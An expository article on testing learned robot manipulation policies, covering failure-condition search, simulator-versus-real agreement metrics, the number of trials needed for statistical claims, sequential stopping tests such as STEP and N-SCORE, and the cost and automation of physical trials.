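# Testing learned robot policies when physical trials are slow, costly and risky

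## What is tested when a robot policy is tested

A robot policy is a program that turns readings from a robot's cameras and other sensors, usually together with an instruction, into movements. Engineers used to write these programs by hand. A learned policy instead gets its behaviour from training data, most often recordings of a robot doing the task correctly. This has let robots fold shirts and core apples, which are very hard to program step by step. But nobody can tell where a learned policy will fail by reading the program, so engineers have to test it, which is slow on a real robot.

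Testers cannot easily guess which changes in conditions will make a policy fail. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm at Google DeepMind to pick objects off a table, using more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects in varied places. The policy succeeded in about 65% of attempts under its training conditions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut that to about 10%, while having a person stand closer to the table than anyone had in the training data left the success rate roughly unchanged.

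Many people would have predicted the opposite. The training scenes had objects all over the table, so the policy might be expected to cope with a small change in height, while a human body is a large and unfamiliar thing to have in the picture. One possible explanation, easy to give only once the result is known, is that a different table height shifts where every object appears to the overhead camera, and a bystander shifts none of them. Majumdar and colleagues also trained a policy of a different design for the same task. It too succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, but blue lighting and the changed table height lowered its success rate more. They ran 30 trials per policy in ordinary conditions and at least 20 in each changed one. A fall from 65% to 10% is far more than luck would produce with that many trials. The finding that success stayed "roughly where it was" is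 less certain, because a moderate drop could go undetected in 20 trials.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Most learned policies for handling objects are trained by behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's command at each moment. Training then adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded command. One common version of training looks for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ, l) over all the recordings, where oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ the demonstrated action and l the instruction. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the human operator with motion-planning software, which picked an object at random, planned a grasp and checked whether it had worked. All their demonstrations took place under the same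 lighting, over the same pink mat, with blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit.

This procedure does not separate the features of a scene that matter from those that happened to be there, because it penalizes the network's errors only on recorded scenes. The network's behavior on a scene outside the recordings, such as one with a green mat, is a by-product of training and may or may not be acceptable.

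A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, and it takes its instructions in words. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the term to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google's researchers took an existing model of images and text and trained it further on about 130,000 remote-controlled demonstrations. RT-2 receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, such as "move coke can to Taylor Swift" when a photograph of the singer is on the counter. It returns eight numbers, seven of which set the gripper's target position, its angle and how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one task. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*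 (2026) reports that other models of this kind output continuous quantities such as velocities or joint torques, but that most of them still learn by behaviour cloning. For a tester, the main difference is that the wording of the instruction is another input to vary.

By late 2026, general language models also control robots. Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify gripper positions directly, without a robotics model to carry out its instructions. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every dedicated robot policy in its index of robot-control benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 test runs with a simulated humanoid. These models are still slow and expensive to run, but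 they take in images and output movements, so a tester can treat them like any other policy.

### One physical trial

A physical trial is one attempt at a task by a policy on a real robot, from a set starting scene to a scored result. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports 1,800 trials that a group at the Toyota Research Institute ran under a strict routine. The operator first moves the objects by hand until the live camera image lines up with a picture of the wanted scene laid over it. The policy then computes sixteen short steps of movement, the robot executes the first eight in a little under a second, and the policy computes again from new images. The operator decides when to end the run, answers a list of yes-or-no questions about it ("robot grasped the apple"), and puts everything back in its starting place,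 which is called the reset. When the team compares several policies, it runs each from the same starting scene, in random order, and the operator does not know which one is running.

The usual result is a success rate, the share of trials in which the policy completes the task. This leaves out how far the policy got in the trials it failed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports on one policy that flipped a pancake in all 23 runs but got it onto the plate in only 4. Many testers therefore also give partial credit. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both simulated and real robots, has three people independently score each real trial on completed sub-steps as well as the final outcome, and averages their scores.

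Testers need a written definition of success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of their team once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, set the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two of them called the run a failure and one called it a success. Written questions reduce such disagreement. When separate reviewers at Toyota re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of those they re-scored. The rule for ending a run can affect the result more than the choice of scorer. On a task of turning a mug the right way up, the Toyota policies did better on the real robot than in simulation, where every run had a time limit. When the team cut the real recordings off at the same limit, the real success rates were similarly low. Testers also need a rule for interrupted runs. *Rho* (2026) counts a trial as a failure if the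 policy's own behaviour interrupts it, and repeats the trial if an unrelated camera or hardware fault spoiled it before the policy had properly begun.

Repeating the same starting scenes helps researchers detect other changes in the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting scenes. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran it again from the same four scenes, and it failed all 8 runs. Nobody had meant to change the test, but because the scenes matched, the researchers could at least tell that something else about the surroundings had probably changed.

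### Conditions, and how they multiply

Conditions like those in a policy's training data are its nominal conditions. If the lighting, the table height or something else differs, the conditions are off-nominal. Each feature a tester can vary is an environmental factor. Majumdar and colleagues varied twelve factors, one at a time: red, green and blue lighting; red, green and blue table backgrounds; four distracting objects (a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop and a candle); a person near the table; and the table's height.

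Red teaming means deliberately searching for conditions or instructions that make a system fail or act unsafely. The term comes from the military, where one team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Majumdar and colleagues coined "predictive red teaming" for a harder version, in which the tester must find conditions in which a policy performs poorly without running the robot in them. Ranking these conditions by how much they degrade performance is enough to decide where to collect more training data. Deciding where the robot may safely work requires the success rate under each condition. The method Majumdar and colleagues use edits ordinary camera images to show the changed condition, but any method that substitutes for physical trials faces the same problem.

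A tester can only rank the factors that someone has thought of. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, put ordinary mirrors into simulated scenes and tested five policies, including GPT-6 Astra. Without mirrors, all five succeeded in between 60.8% and 72.5% of runs. Averaged over three arrangements of mirrors, the drop in success rate ranged from 10.8 percentage points for Astra to 56.7 for Rex-M1 Preview. On a mirrored tabletop, Rex-M1 Preview fell from 66.7% to 4.2%. Some robots reached for the reflections. The policies had different limits on running time, so the figures do not compare them fairly, but they do show how little a nominal success rate reveals, since Astra and Rex-M1 Preview were less than two points apart without mirrors. Two further policies on real robots also did worse overall with a mirror beside the workspace or as the tabletop.

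The number of test conditions multiplies when factors are combined. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varied only three factors. It used an 11 by 11 grid of object positions on a table, three table heights and three viewpoints for the scene camera, which makes 121 × 3 × 3 = 1,089 combinations. Some were out of the arm's reach, and in one task some would have made the objects overlap. That left 804 valid combinations for each of two tasks and 723 for a third, so running the policy once in each took 2,331 trials. The twelve changes in the DeepMind experiment would multiply similarly. Four kinds of lighting (including the normal one), four backgrounds, four distracting objects each present or absent, a person present or absent and two table heights give 4 × 4 × 16 × 2 × 2 = 1,024 scenes, which would take more than 20,000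 trials at 20 per scene.

When Liao and colleagues ran their full grid of tests, the effects of separate factors roughly added up. The loss from changing both the camera viewpoint and the table height, for example, was about the sum of the losses from changing each alone. If that held generally, a tester could measure each factor separately and add the losses instead of testing every combination. But three tasks, three factors and one fine-tuned model are thin evidence that it does.

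Liao and colleagues also found that object position mattered most in their tests, camera viewpoint slightly less, and table height least. This need not contradict the DeepMind result on table height. Liao and colleagues had trained their policy with the table at one inch and at three inches above a reference level, and the unfamiliar height was the two inches in between. The danger of each factor depends on the training data and on how far the tester moves it, so a list of dangerous factors from one laboratory is a weak guide in another. Results can also be surprising under nominal conditions. The policy did much worse at one inch than at three, although it had equal numbers of demonstrations at both heights.

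### Judging a substitute for physical trials

Because there are so many combinations to test, testers look for a cheaper substitute for physical trials, such as simulation. To check whether they can trust the substitute, they compare the success rate it predicts for each case with the real one. The cases may be several policies on one task or several conditions for one policy. Testers commonly use four measures of how well the predicted and real rates agree.

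Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the pairs lie along a straight line. With real rates Rᵢ, predicted rates Sᵢ and their averages R̄ and S̄,

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means a perfect rising line. Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a case's real rank and its predicted rank, and there are n cases without ties, then

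ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

The average error is the plain average of |Rᵢ − Sᵢ|, the distance between each prediction and the truth.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added the fourth measure because they found the two correlations wanting. They had built a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER, and their aim was to get policies into the right order, not to reproduce each success rate exactly. Pearson correlation marks a simulator down for a curved relationship even if the order is perfect, and when all the policies are about equally good, small accidents in the real trials can swing it widely. Spearman correlation treats every swap of neighbours alike, whether the two policies differ by one point or by forty. Their mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, weighs each mistake in the order by the real difference at stake:

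MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the substitute puts i and j in the wrong order] )

The bracket equals 1 when the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. The metric takes the worst misordering involving each of the N policies, measured by the gap in real success rate, and averages these values. The average is zero when no policies are misordered.

Suppose that three policies have these rates:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Real rank | Predicted rank |
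|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |

Pearson correlation is about 0.86, which many readers would take as a sign of a good simulator. The average error is (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.15. Spearman correlation is only 0.5, because the predictions rank A and B in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.20, which is the worst violation for both A and B, while C has none, so MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. Anyone choosing a policy from these predictions would pick B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's. If A's real rate had been 0.61, Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but MMRV would fall below 0.01, which is appropriate because choosing B would then barely reduce real success.

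MMRV is limited too, because it does not measure how far predictions are from the real results. Predictions of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03 for the same three policies would get a perfect score on MMRV and both correlations, despite an average error of 0.51. They could be used to choose the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to deploy.

The measures also disagree in practice. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action models on real robots and in several simulated benchmarks, including SIMPLER and the newer REALM. When the scene's appearance changed, SIMPLER had the higher Spearman correlation (0.7 against 0.6) and, unlike REALM, ranked the best policy first. But REALM had the better (lower) MMRV, 0.046 against 0.102, because the policies it misranked performed more similarly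 on the real robots.

The result also depends on which cases go into the calculation. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 method-task pairs to compute its correlations, but computes MMRV within each task. Pooling gives more data, but part of a pooled correlation may arise because tasks that are hard in the simulator are also hard in reality, which doesn't help someone choose between two policies for one task.

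None of the four measures distinguishes between two kinds of mistake that matter to a tester looking for weak conditions. A false alarm is a predicted weakness that the real robot does not have, and a missed weakness is a real one that was not predicted. The natural guess about the DeepMind policy was wrong in both ways, with a false alarm about the person and a missed weakness about the table.

Simulators can also misjudge which kinds of change harm a policy most. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* scores each kind of change from 0 for the least damaging to 1 for the most damaging for each policy, then averages the scores over five policies. On real robots, changes in the look of the scene scored 0.008, nearly harmless compared with the other kinds, but in SIMPLER they scored 0.540. Unfamiliar objects were the most damaging change for every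 policy on real robots, scoring 1.000, but they scored only 0.297 in another benchmark, VLA-Arena. Rearranged scenes scored worst in VLA-Arena, so a tester who relied on it would have concentrated on those instead. The scores are relative, so they do not show how many points of success a policy lost. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects, so its scores compare three kinds of change instead of four.

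Missing a weakness is worse than raising a false alarm. A few physical trials in the suspect condition will expose a false alarm, but when a weakness is missed, nobody has a reason to run those trials, and it can stay hidden until the robot is at work in that condition.

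## How many trials a claim needs and when to stop

A few physical trials can settle a question only when the effect is large. Chance affects every trial, because objects never lie in exactly the same place twice and many policies choose their movements partly at random. Two sets of 20 trials with the same policy will usually produce different success rates. The binomial distribution describes how widely those rates vary, and a tester can use it to work out how many trials a claim needs.

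### The uncertainty of one success rate

Suppose that a policy has a true success rate p, and that each of n trials succeeds with that probability, independently of the others. The probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among n trials. The measured rate k/n has an average of p and a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 20, that is 0.107, or nearly 11 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the measured rate, so 13 successes in 20 trials gives 65%, with a range of about 44% to 86%.

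This shortcut fails with few trials or extreme results. After 20 successes in 20 trials it gives a range of zero width, as if the policy could never fail. The exact method, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, works from the binomial formula itself. For 13 successes in 20 trials, its two ends are the true rates that satisfy

P(13 or more successes, if the true rate is p_low) = 0.025

P(13 or fewer successes, if the true rate is p_high) = 0.025

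The solutions are 0.408 and 0.846, so the tester should report 65% with a 95% interval of about 41% to 85%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Majumdar and colleagues measured a success rate similar to two in 20 after changing the table's height. Two successes in 20 trials give an interval of about 1% to 32%, so the new rate remains quite uncertain.

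The width of an uncertainty interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty after 10 trials at about ±30 points for a success rate near 50% and ±19 points for one near 90%. With 100 trials, these shrink to ±10 and ±6. Getting to ±5 points at a rate near 50% takes about 385 trials.

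Most published tests are far smaller. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None of the 13 gave confidence intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, does give them, for every possible result out of ten. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and even ten out of ten allows a true rate of 72%. (These are Wilson intervals, a better approximation than the shortcut above. The exact interval for ten out of ten starts at 69%.)

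### Telling two policies apart

A comparison has two uncertain rates instead of one. It can also go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a verdict that the policies differ when they do not, and testers conventionally hold its probability to 5%. The test's power is its probability of detecting a difference that does exist, and the usual target is 80%. For true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each policy needs is roughly

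n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. For 65% against 75%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 325 trials of each policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar figure, 356, for 60% against 70%.

By the same reasoning, with 30 trials in ordinary conditions and 20 in a changed one, the DeepMind experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate only if it fell from 65% to about 28% or lower. A bystander could therefore have lowered the success rate by 15 or 20 percentage points without the test detecting it.

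Running both policies from the same starting scenes can reduce the number of trials. Scenes in which both succeed or both fail then drop out of the comparison, and only the scenes in which they disagree count. If they disagree in a share d of scenes and their success rates differ by Δ, the number of matched pairs needed is about

(1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot-hand research, proposes 57 pairs of trials, matched by scene, to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. Without matching, telling a 40% success rate from a 60% one would take about 94 trials per policy. The survey gets 57 by assuming that exactly one policy succeeds in 30% of scenes, but it acknowledges that the literature does not report this figure. If the policies' failures do not depend on the scene, matching does not reduce the number of trials needed.

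For a 5-point difference, the formula gives about 310 pairs if the policies disagree in 10% of scenes and 780 if they disagree in 25%. Arkhangelskiy gives a range of 600 to 1,500, which matches the formula only if each pair is counted as two runs. Either way, the usual 10 to 20 trials are far too few.

### Why testing slows as policies improve

At a recent workshop on self-improving robots, Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna said that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because tests of a model that already performs well are slow to give a clear result (Paxton, 2026).

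Improvements to an already good policy take many trials to detect because they are small, and the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in success rates. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, and telling 95% from 97% takes about 1,500 trials of each policy. For a difference of a given size, high success rates need fewer trials than middling ones because their results vary less. Telling 85% from 95% takes about 137 trials per policy, compared with 325 for 65% and 75%.

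The pattern is clearer in terms of failures. Each row below compares a policy with one that fails half as often.

| Success rates | Failure rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 50% and 25% | about 55 |
| 80% and 90% | 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 98% and 99% | 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

Each halving of the failure rate is arguably an equal achievement, but the number of trials needed to demonstrate it rises roughly in inverse proportion to the failure rate. This now affects many tests. On five benchmarks that Playground follows, the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of the tasks in August 2026, and on 43% of them by November.

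### Showing that failures are rare

Someone deciding where a robot may safely work needs an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose a policy completes n trials without any failure. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy succeeds in all n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This approximation is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Twenty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14% (3/20 gives 15%), and fifty show that it is below about 6%. These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk that the true failure rate is above the limit. Physical AI gives a two-sided version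 for 20 successes in 20 trials, in which the lowest plausible success rate is 83.2%.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. The tester has to plan for those extra trials in advance, because continuing after a failure until the total looks good enough is a form of the peeking discussed below.

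A policy must also fail much less often than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has about a 74% chance. The claim also covers only the conditions tested, so 3,000 clean trials at one table height give no limit on the failure rate at another.

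### Why the worst of twelve conditions looks worse than it is

A tester looking for weak conditions measures the policy's success rate in several and picks out the lowest. That rate will tend to be below the true one, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose the tester runs 20 trials in each of twelve conditions, and the policy's true success rate is 65% in all of them. The lowest of the twelve measured rates will still average about 47%, and in 79% of such experiments at least one condition will score 50% or less.

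The condition with the lowest success rate has usually had some bad luck, whether or not it is also harder than the others, so its rate will tend to rise in a second set of trials. Conversely, when a developer tests many checkpoints and keeps the one that scores best, its score will tend to fall in a retest.

Testing each of twelve conditions separately at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error limit by the number of tests, which here means testing each condition at about 0.4%. Keeping 80% power then takes about 75% more trials per condition.

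It is often cheaper to use the first trials only to choose which conditions look harmful, and to estimate success rates in those conditions from fresh trials alone. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes something similar, with 40 trials per condition to rank the conditions, then 101 in both the suspect condition and ordinary conditions before claiming that the change did harm. Nobody has yet run that protocol. The drop Majumdar and colleagues found at the changed table height is far too big to be explained by the bias that comes from picking out a condition because it did badly. That bias could explain a condition scoring 15 points below the rest in 20 trials.

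### Why an ordinary test cannot stop early

An ordinary significance test limits false positives to 5% only if the tester looks at the results once, after a number of trials chosen in advance. If a tester plans 325 trials per policy but stops after 30 because one policy is far ahead, that limit no longer holds.

Even when the two policies are equally good, the gap between their measured rates fluctuates as trials accumulate. A tester who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant gap gets a false positive if the gap crosses the threshold at any check. The chance of this is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. Running extra trials after an inconclusive test, then testing again on all the trials combined, causes the same problem.

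Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, showed in simulation that Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, exceeded its error limit when they applied it after every trial. Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, so it accounts for repeated checks of the results from the start.

Before testing begins, the tester sets an error limit α* (usually 5%) and a maximum number of trials per policy, N_max. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the new policy is no better than the old one. After each further trial of both policies, the tester knows three numbers: the old policy's successes, the new policy's successes, and how many trials each has had. For every combination of these, STEP prescribes one of three choices:

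- continue, and run one more trial of each policy;
- reject the null hypothesis, and conclude that the new policy is better;
- accept the null hypothesis, which in this method means concluding that the old policy is better.

If the trials run out first, there is no verdict. The ideal rule would make the following quantity as small as possible:

(expected number of trials before stopping) + c · (chance of missing a real improvement)

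The test would keep the chance of a false positive at or below α* whenever the new policy's true success rate is no higher than the baseline's. The constant c sets how many extra trials the tester would accept to avoid missing an improvement.

STEP approximates this rule by gradually raising the allowed risk of error up to the limit. With a limit of 5% and a maximum of 50 trials, the allowed risk rises by 0.1 percentage points at each step. For each step, a computer calculates how likely two equally good policies are to reach each possible combination of successes, using about 100 different success rates. It then marks as many combinations for rejection as it can without the total risk exceeding the amount allowed so far. The computer does all this before the first physical trial, so during the test the tester only has to look up the current score.

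### What sequential testing saves

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded trials in which two robot arms folded a towel. They compared two checkpoints from one training run, which had succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached the correct conclusion after 19 trials of each. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it would have needed 23, so raising the maximum adds few trials when the difference is large.

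Another comparison is closer to a search for weak conditions, because it tested one policy in two sets of scenes. The policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials in familiar scenes, but in only 28% with a different towel and mug. STEP needed only 8 trials in each set to detect the difference when the maximum was 50, and 13 when the maximum was 500.

STEP saved no trials when the success rates were close. A policy called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials, and in 59% of 100 trials when distracting objects appeared more often. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 76%. STEP and two older sequential tests were inconclusive on both Octo's apparent drop and OpenVLA's apparent lead. If the true rates matched the measured ones, even an idealised test designed with those rates known in advance would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of a conclusive result.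 A hundred trials were too few to tell the rates apart, so the inconclusive results do not show that the rates are equal.

In simulation, Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of Octo on three tasks, with up to 500 runs per policy on each. STEP needed 36 runs per policy for the easiest comparison, 131 for the next and 225 for the hardest, so no single fixed number would have suited all three. The total was 392 runs per policy instead of 1,500. The paper's headline saving of up to 32% is smaller because it is measured against earlier sequential tests rather than a fixed-size test.

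A test that can stop early tends to do so when the measured gap happens to be large, so that gap is usually an overestimate and an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid. The tester can instead report a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that hold at every trial count at once.

All these calculations, sequential or not, also assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) breaks this assumption. Its robots perform a set of simulated factory tasks one after another without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the last one left. Counting every job as an independent trial would make the results look more certain than they are. Arkhangelskiy had a milder form of this problem in a real-robot test where each run contained about four placements of an object. Placements in the same run tended to be fast or slow together, so between two and three of them gave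 about as much information as one independent placement.

The order of trials also matters. In Arkhangelskiy's test, moving the camera to the side opposite the destination bin lowered one policy's completion rate from 57.8% to 35.6%. If all of one policy's trials had come before such a change and all of the other's after it, the camera's effect could have been mistaken for a difference between the policies, and no stopping rule would have prevented that. Running the policies in random order within the same session protects against this.

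### How partial credit shortens a test

Partial credit records progress in failed trials and can also make scores less noisy. *SHAPE* (2026), a paper on training robot hands, points out that a score x between 0 and 1 with average μ has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of at most μ(1 − μ), because x² never exceeds x. Scores of only 0 and 1 always reach that maximum. When their average is 0.5, their variance is 0.25, while scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have the same average and a variance of 0.083. If the gap between two policies is the same on both scales, the evenly spread scores need a third as many trials.

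Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built a sequential test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each trial of both policies, it multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program chooses from earlier trials only. The tester stops and declares the new policy better as soon as X reaches 1/α*, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

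If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so X does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it. Unlike STEP, the method stays valid without a maximum number of trials.

Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. If the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, X grows by half. If both fail, a success-or-failure score leaves X unchanged, and the tester learns nothing from the trial. With partial credit, the new policy might score 0.8 for its failed attempt and the old one 0.2, and X would be multiplied by 1.3. On difficult tasks, most of the gain from partial credit comes from trials where both policies fail.

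Snyder and colleagues tried the method on recorded trials from the Toyota study, comparing policies that had trained on many tasks before specialising with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The partial-credit scores had six to eight levels, depending on the task. The table shows how many trials of each policy STEP needed to reach a verdict using plain success, and how many N-SCORE needed using partial credit.

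| Task | Setting | Plain success | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump vegetables | Simulation | 154 | 38 |
| Put container | Simulation | 169 | 33 |
| Put fruit | Simulation | 40 | 10 |
| Separate fruit | Simulation | 77 | 18 |
| Turn upside down | Simulation | none in 200 | none in 200 |
| Bike rotor | Real robot | none in 50 | none in 50 |
| Cut apple | Real robot | none in 50 | 29 |
| Clean litter | Real robot | none in 50 | 36 |
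| Clear counter | Real robot | 23 | 16 |
| Set up breakfast | Real robot | 15 | 12 |

The simulated comparisons took 1,280 runs with plain success and 598 with partial credit, compared with 2,000 for a test of fixed size. On real robots, the totals were 376 and 286, compared with 500. These totals include both policies and count undecided tasks at their full length. Partial credit therefore saved about 70% of the fixed total in simulation and 43% on real robots. It also led to a decision on two real-robot tasks that plain success left undecided. The advantage comes from the partial-credit scores rather than N-SCORE itself, which needed slightly more trials than STEP when both used plain success.

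The drawback is that the test now compares average progress rather than success rates. A policy that completes 40% of its trials and gets nowhere in the rest averages 0.4. One that always stops halfway averages 0.5, so with enough trials the test would rank it higher. Whether it is better depends on what a half-finished task is worth, so the tester has to set the scoring before seeing any results. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), another survey, supports progress scores for long tasks, provided testers also report the success rate.

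Completion times can also help distinguish policies. Arkhangelskiy compared four policies on moving objects between bins, using a test that considers the whole distribution of completion times. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference for two of the three closest pairs, with 25 runs per policy on each of four kinds of object for one pair and 30 for the other. Comparing rates of success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach that level for any of the three pairs. But detecting a difference did not show which policy was better. One policy, ACT, ranked first of the four on how often it beat a human operator's time, but third on average time.

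## What a physical trial costs and how far automation helps

Most of the cost of a physical trial is the time of the person running it. The 2024 comparison of OpenVLA with other policies took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) puts the human labour of resetting scenes, running the policies and recording the results at more than 100 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per rollout. These figures leave out the trials that the developers needed while building the model, which probably multiplied the total several times.

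If each trial takes 2.4 minutes, a person would need 26 hours to run the 650 trials required to tell a 65% success rate from a 75% one. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 120 hours, even if none of the 3,000 trials failed. Running 20 trials in each of 1,024 combined scenes would take about 820 hours, or five months of full-time work.

### What goes into the cost

A person places the objects in the starting scene, watches the run in case the robot needs stopping, scores the result and resets the scene. Meanwhile the trial ties up a robot, wears its motors and gripper, and uses computing time. The robot also costs money while it stands idle, because its owner has paid for it and for the space around it. The average cost of a trial is roughly

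cost per trial = F/n + w·h + k·T/u + d + q

where

- F is the one-off cost of building the test scene, and n is the number of trials that share it;
- w is the hourly cost of labour, and h is the hours of labour per trial for placing objects, watching, scoring and resetting;
- k is the cost of owning the robot per hour, day and night, T is the number of hours that one trial occupies it, and u is the share of all hours in which it is testing;
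- d is the average cost of wear and damage per trial;
- q is the cost of computing, including any fee for running the policy.

Suppose a laboratory buys a robot arm for $3,500 and keeps it for two years. The arm then costs about 20 cents for every hour the laboratory owns it. If it is used for testing 40 of the 168 hours in a week, that comes to about 84 cents per hour of testing. With labour at $30 an hour, a 2.4-minute trial therefore costs 3 cents in hardware and $1.20 in labour. A $25,000 robot would raise the hardware cost to 24 cents per trial, still only a fifth of the labour cost.

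A robot's price matters mainly because it limits who can run trials. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a shared challenge in which about 60 teams entered and the organisers briefly tested three of the entries on a real robot. The robot cost $25,000, probably too much for such a challenge, and suitable robots now cost less than a tenth of that. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), in which the company Dream Labs announces its own robot model, gives $2,000 as the lowest price of a capable two-armed setup.

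Stricter testing also adds labour. In RoboDojo, three people score every real trial. If each spent a minute on it, scoring would take three minutes of labour, which is longer than the average OpenVLA rollout. Substantially reducing the labour per trial therefore means automating scoring, resetting and monitoring, as AutoEval attempts to do.

### How AutoEval runs a trial

Zhou and colleagues built three test stations, each with a small robot arm called a WidowX and a single camera. One has a drawer to open and close, another has a toy sink and a basket for a plastic eggplant, and the third has a cloth to fold. Each trial goes through the same cycle:

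1. The policy under test starts from a valid scene and runs for a fixed number of steps, such as 70 for the drawer.
2. A success classifier, which is a model trained to judge images, labels the final camera image as a success or a failure.
3. A reset policy moves the drawer, eggplant or cloth back to a valid starting position.
4. Another classifier checks the reset, and the robot tries again if it failed.
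5. If about three resets in a row fail, or the robot has a fault it cannot clear, the software sends a message to an operator on call.

To train the success classifier, a person moves the robot by remote control and saves about 1,000 images of finished and unfinished tasks, which takes less than ten minutes. Zhou and colleagues label the images and fine-tune PaliGemma, an existing model that takes images and text as input, to answer a question such as "is the drawer open? answer yes or no". In some scenes the model can also answer "invalid", for example when an object has rolled out of reach. They use a classifier only if it is more than 95% accurate. Otherwise, they collect the images it got wrong and retrain it.

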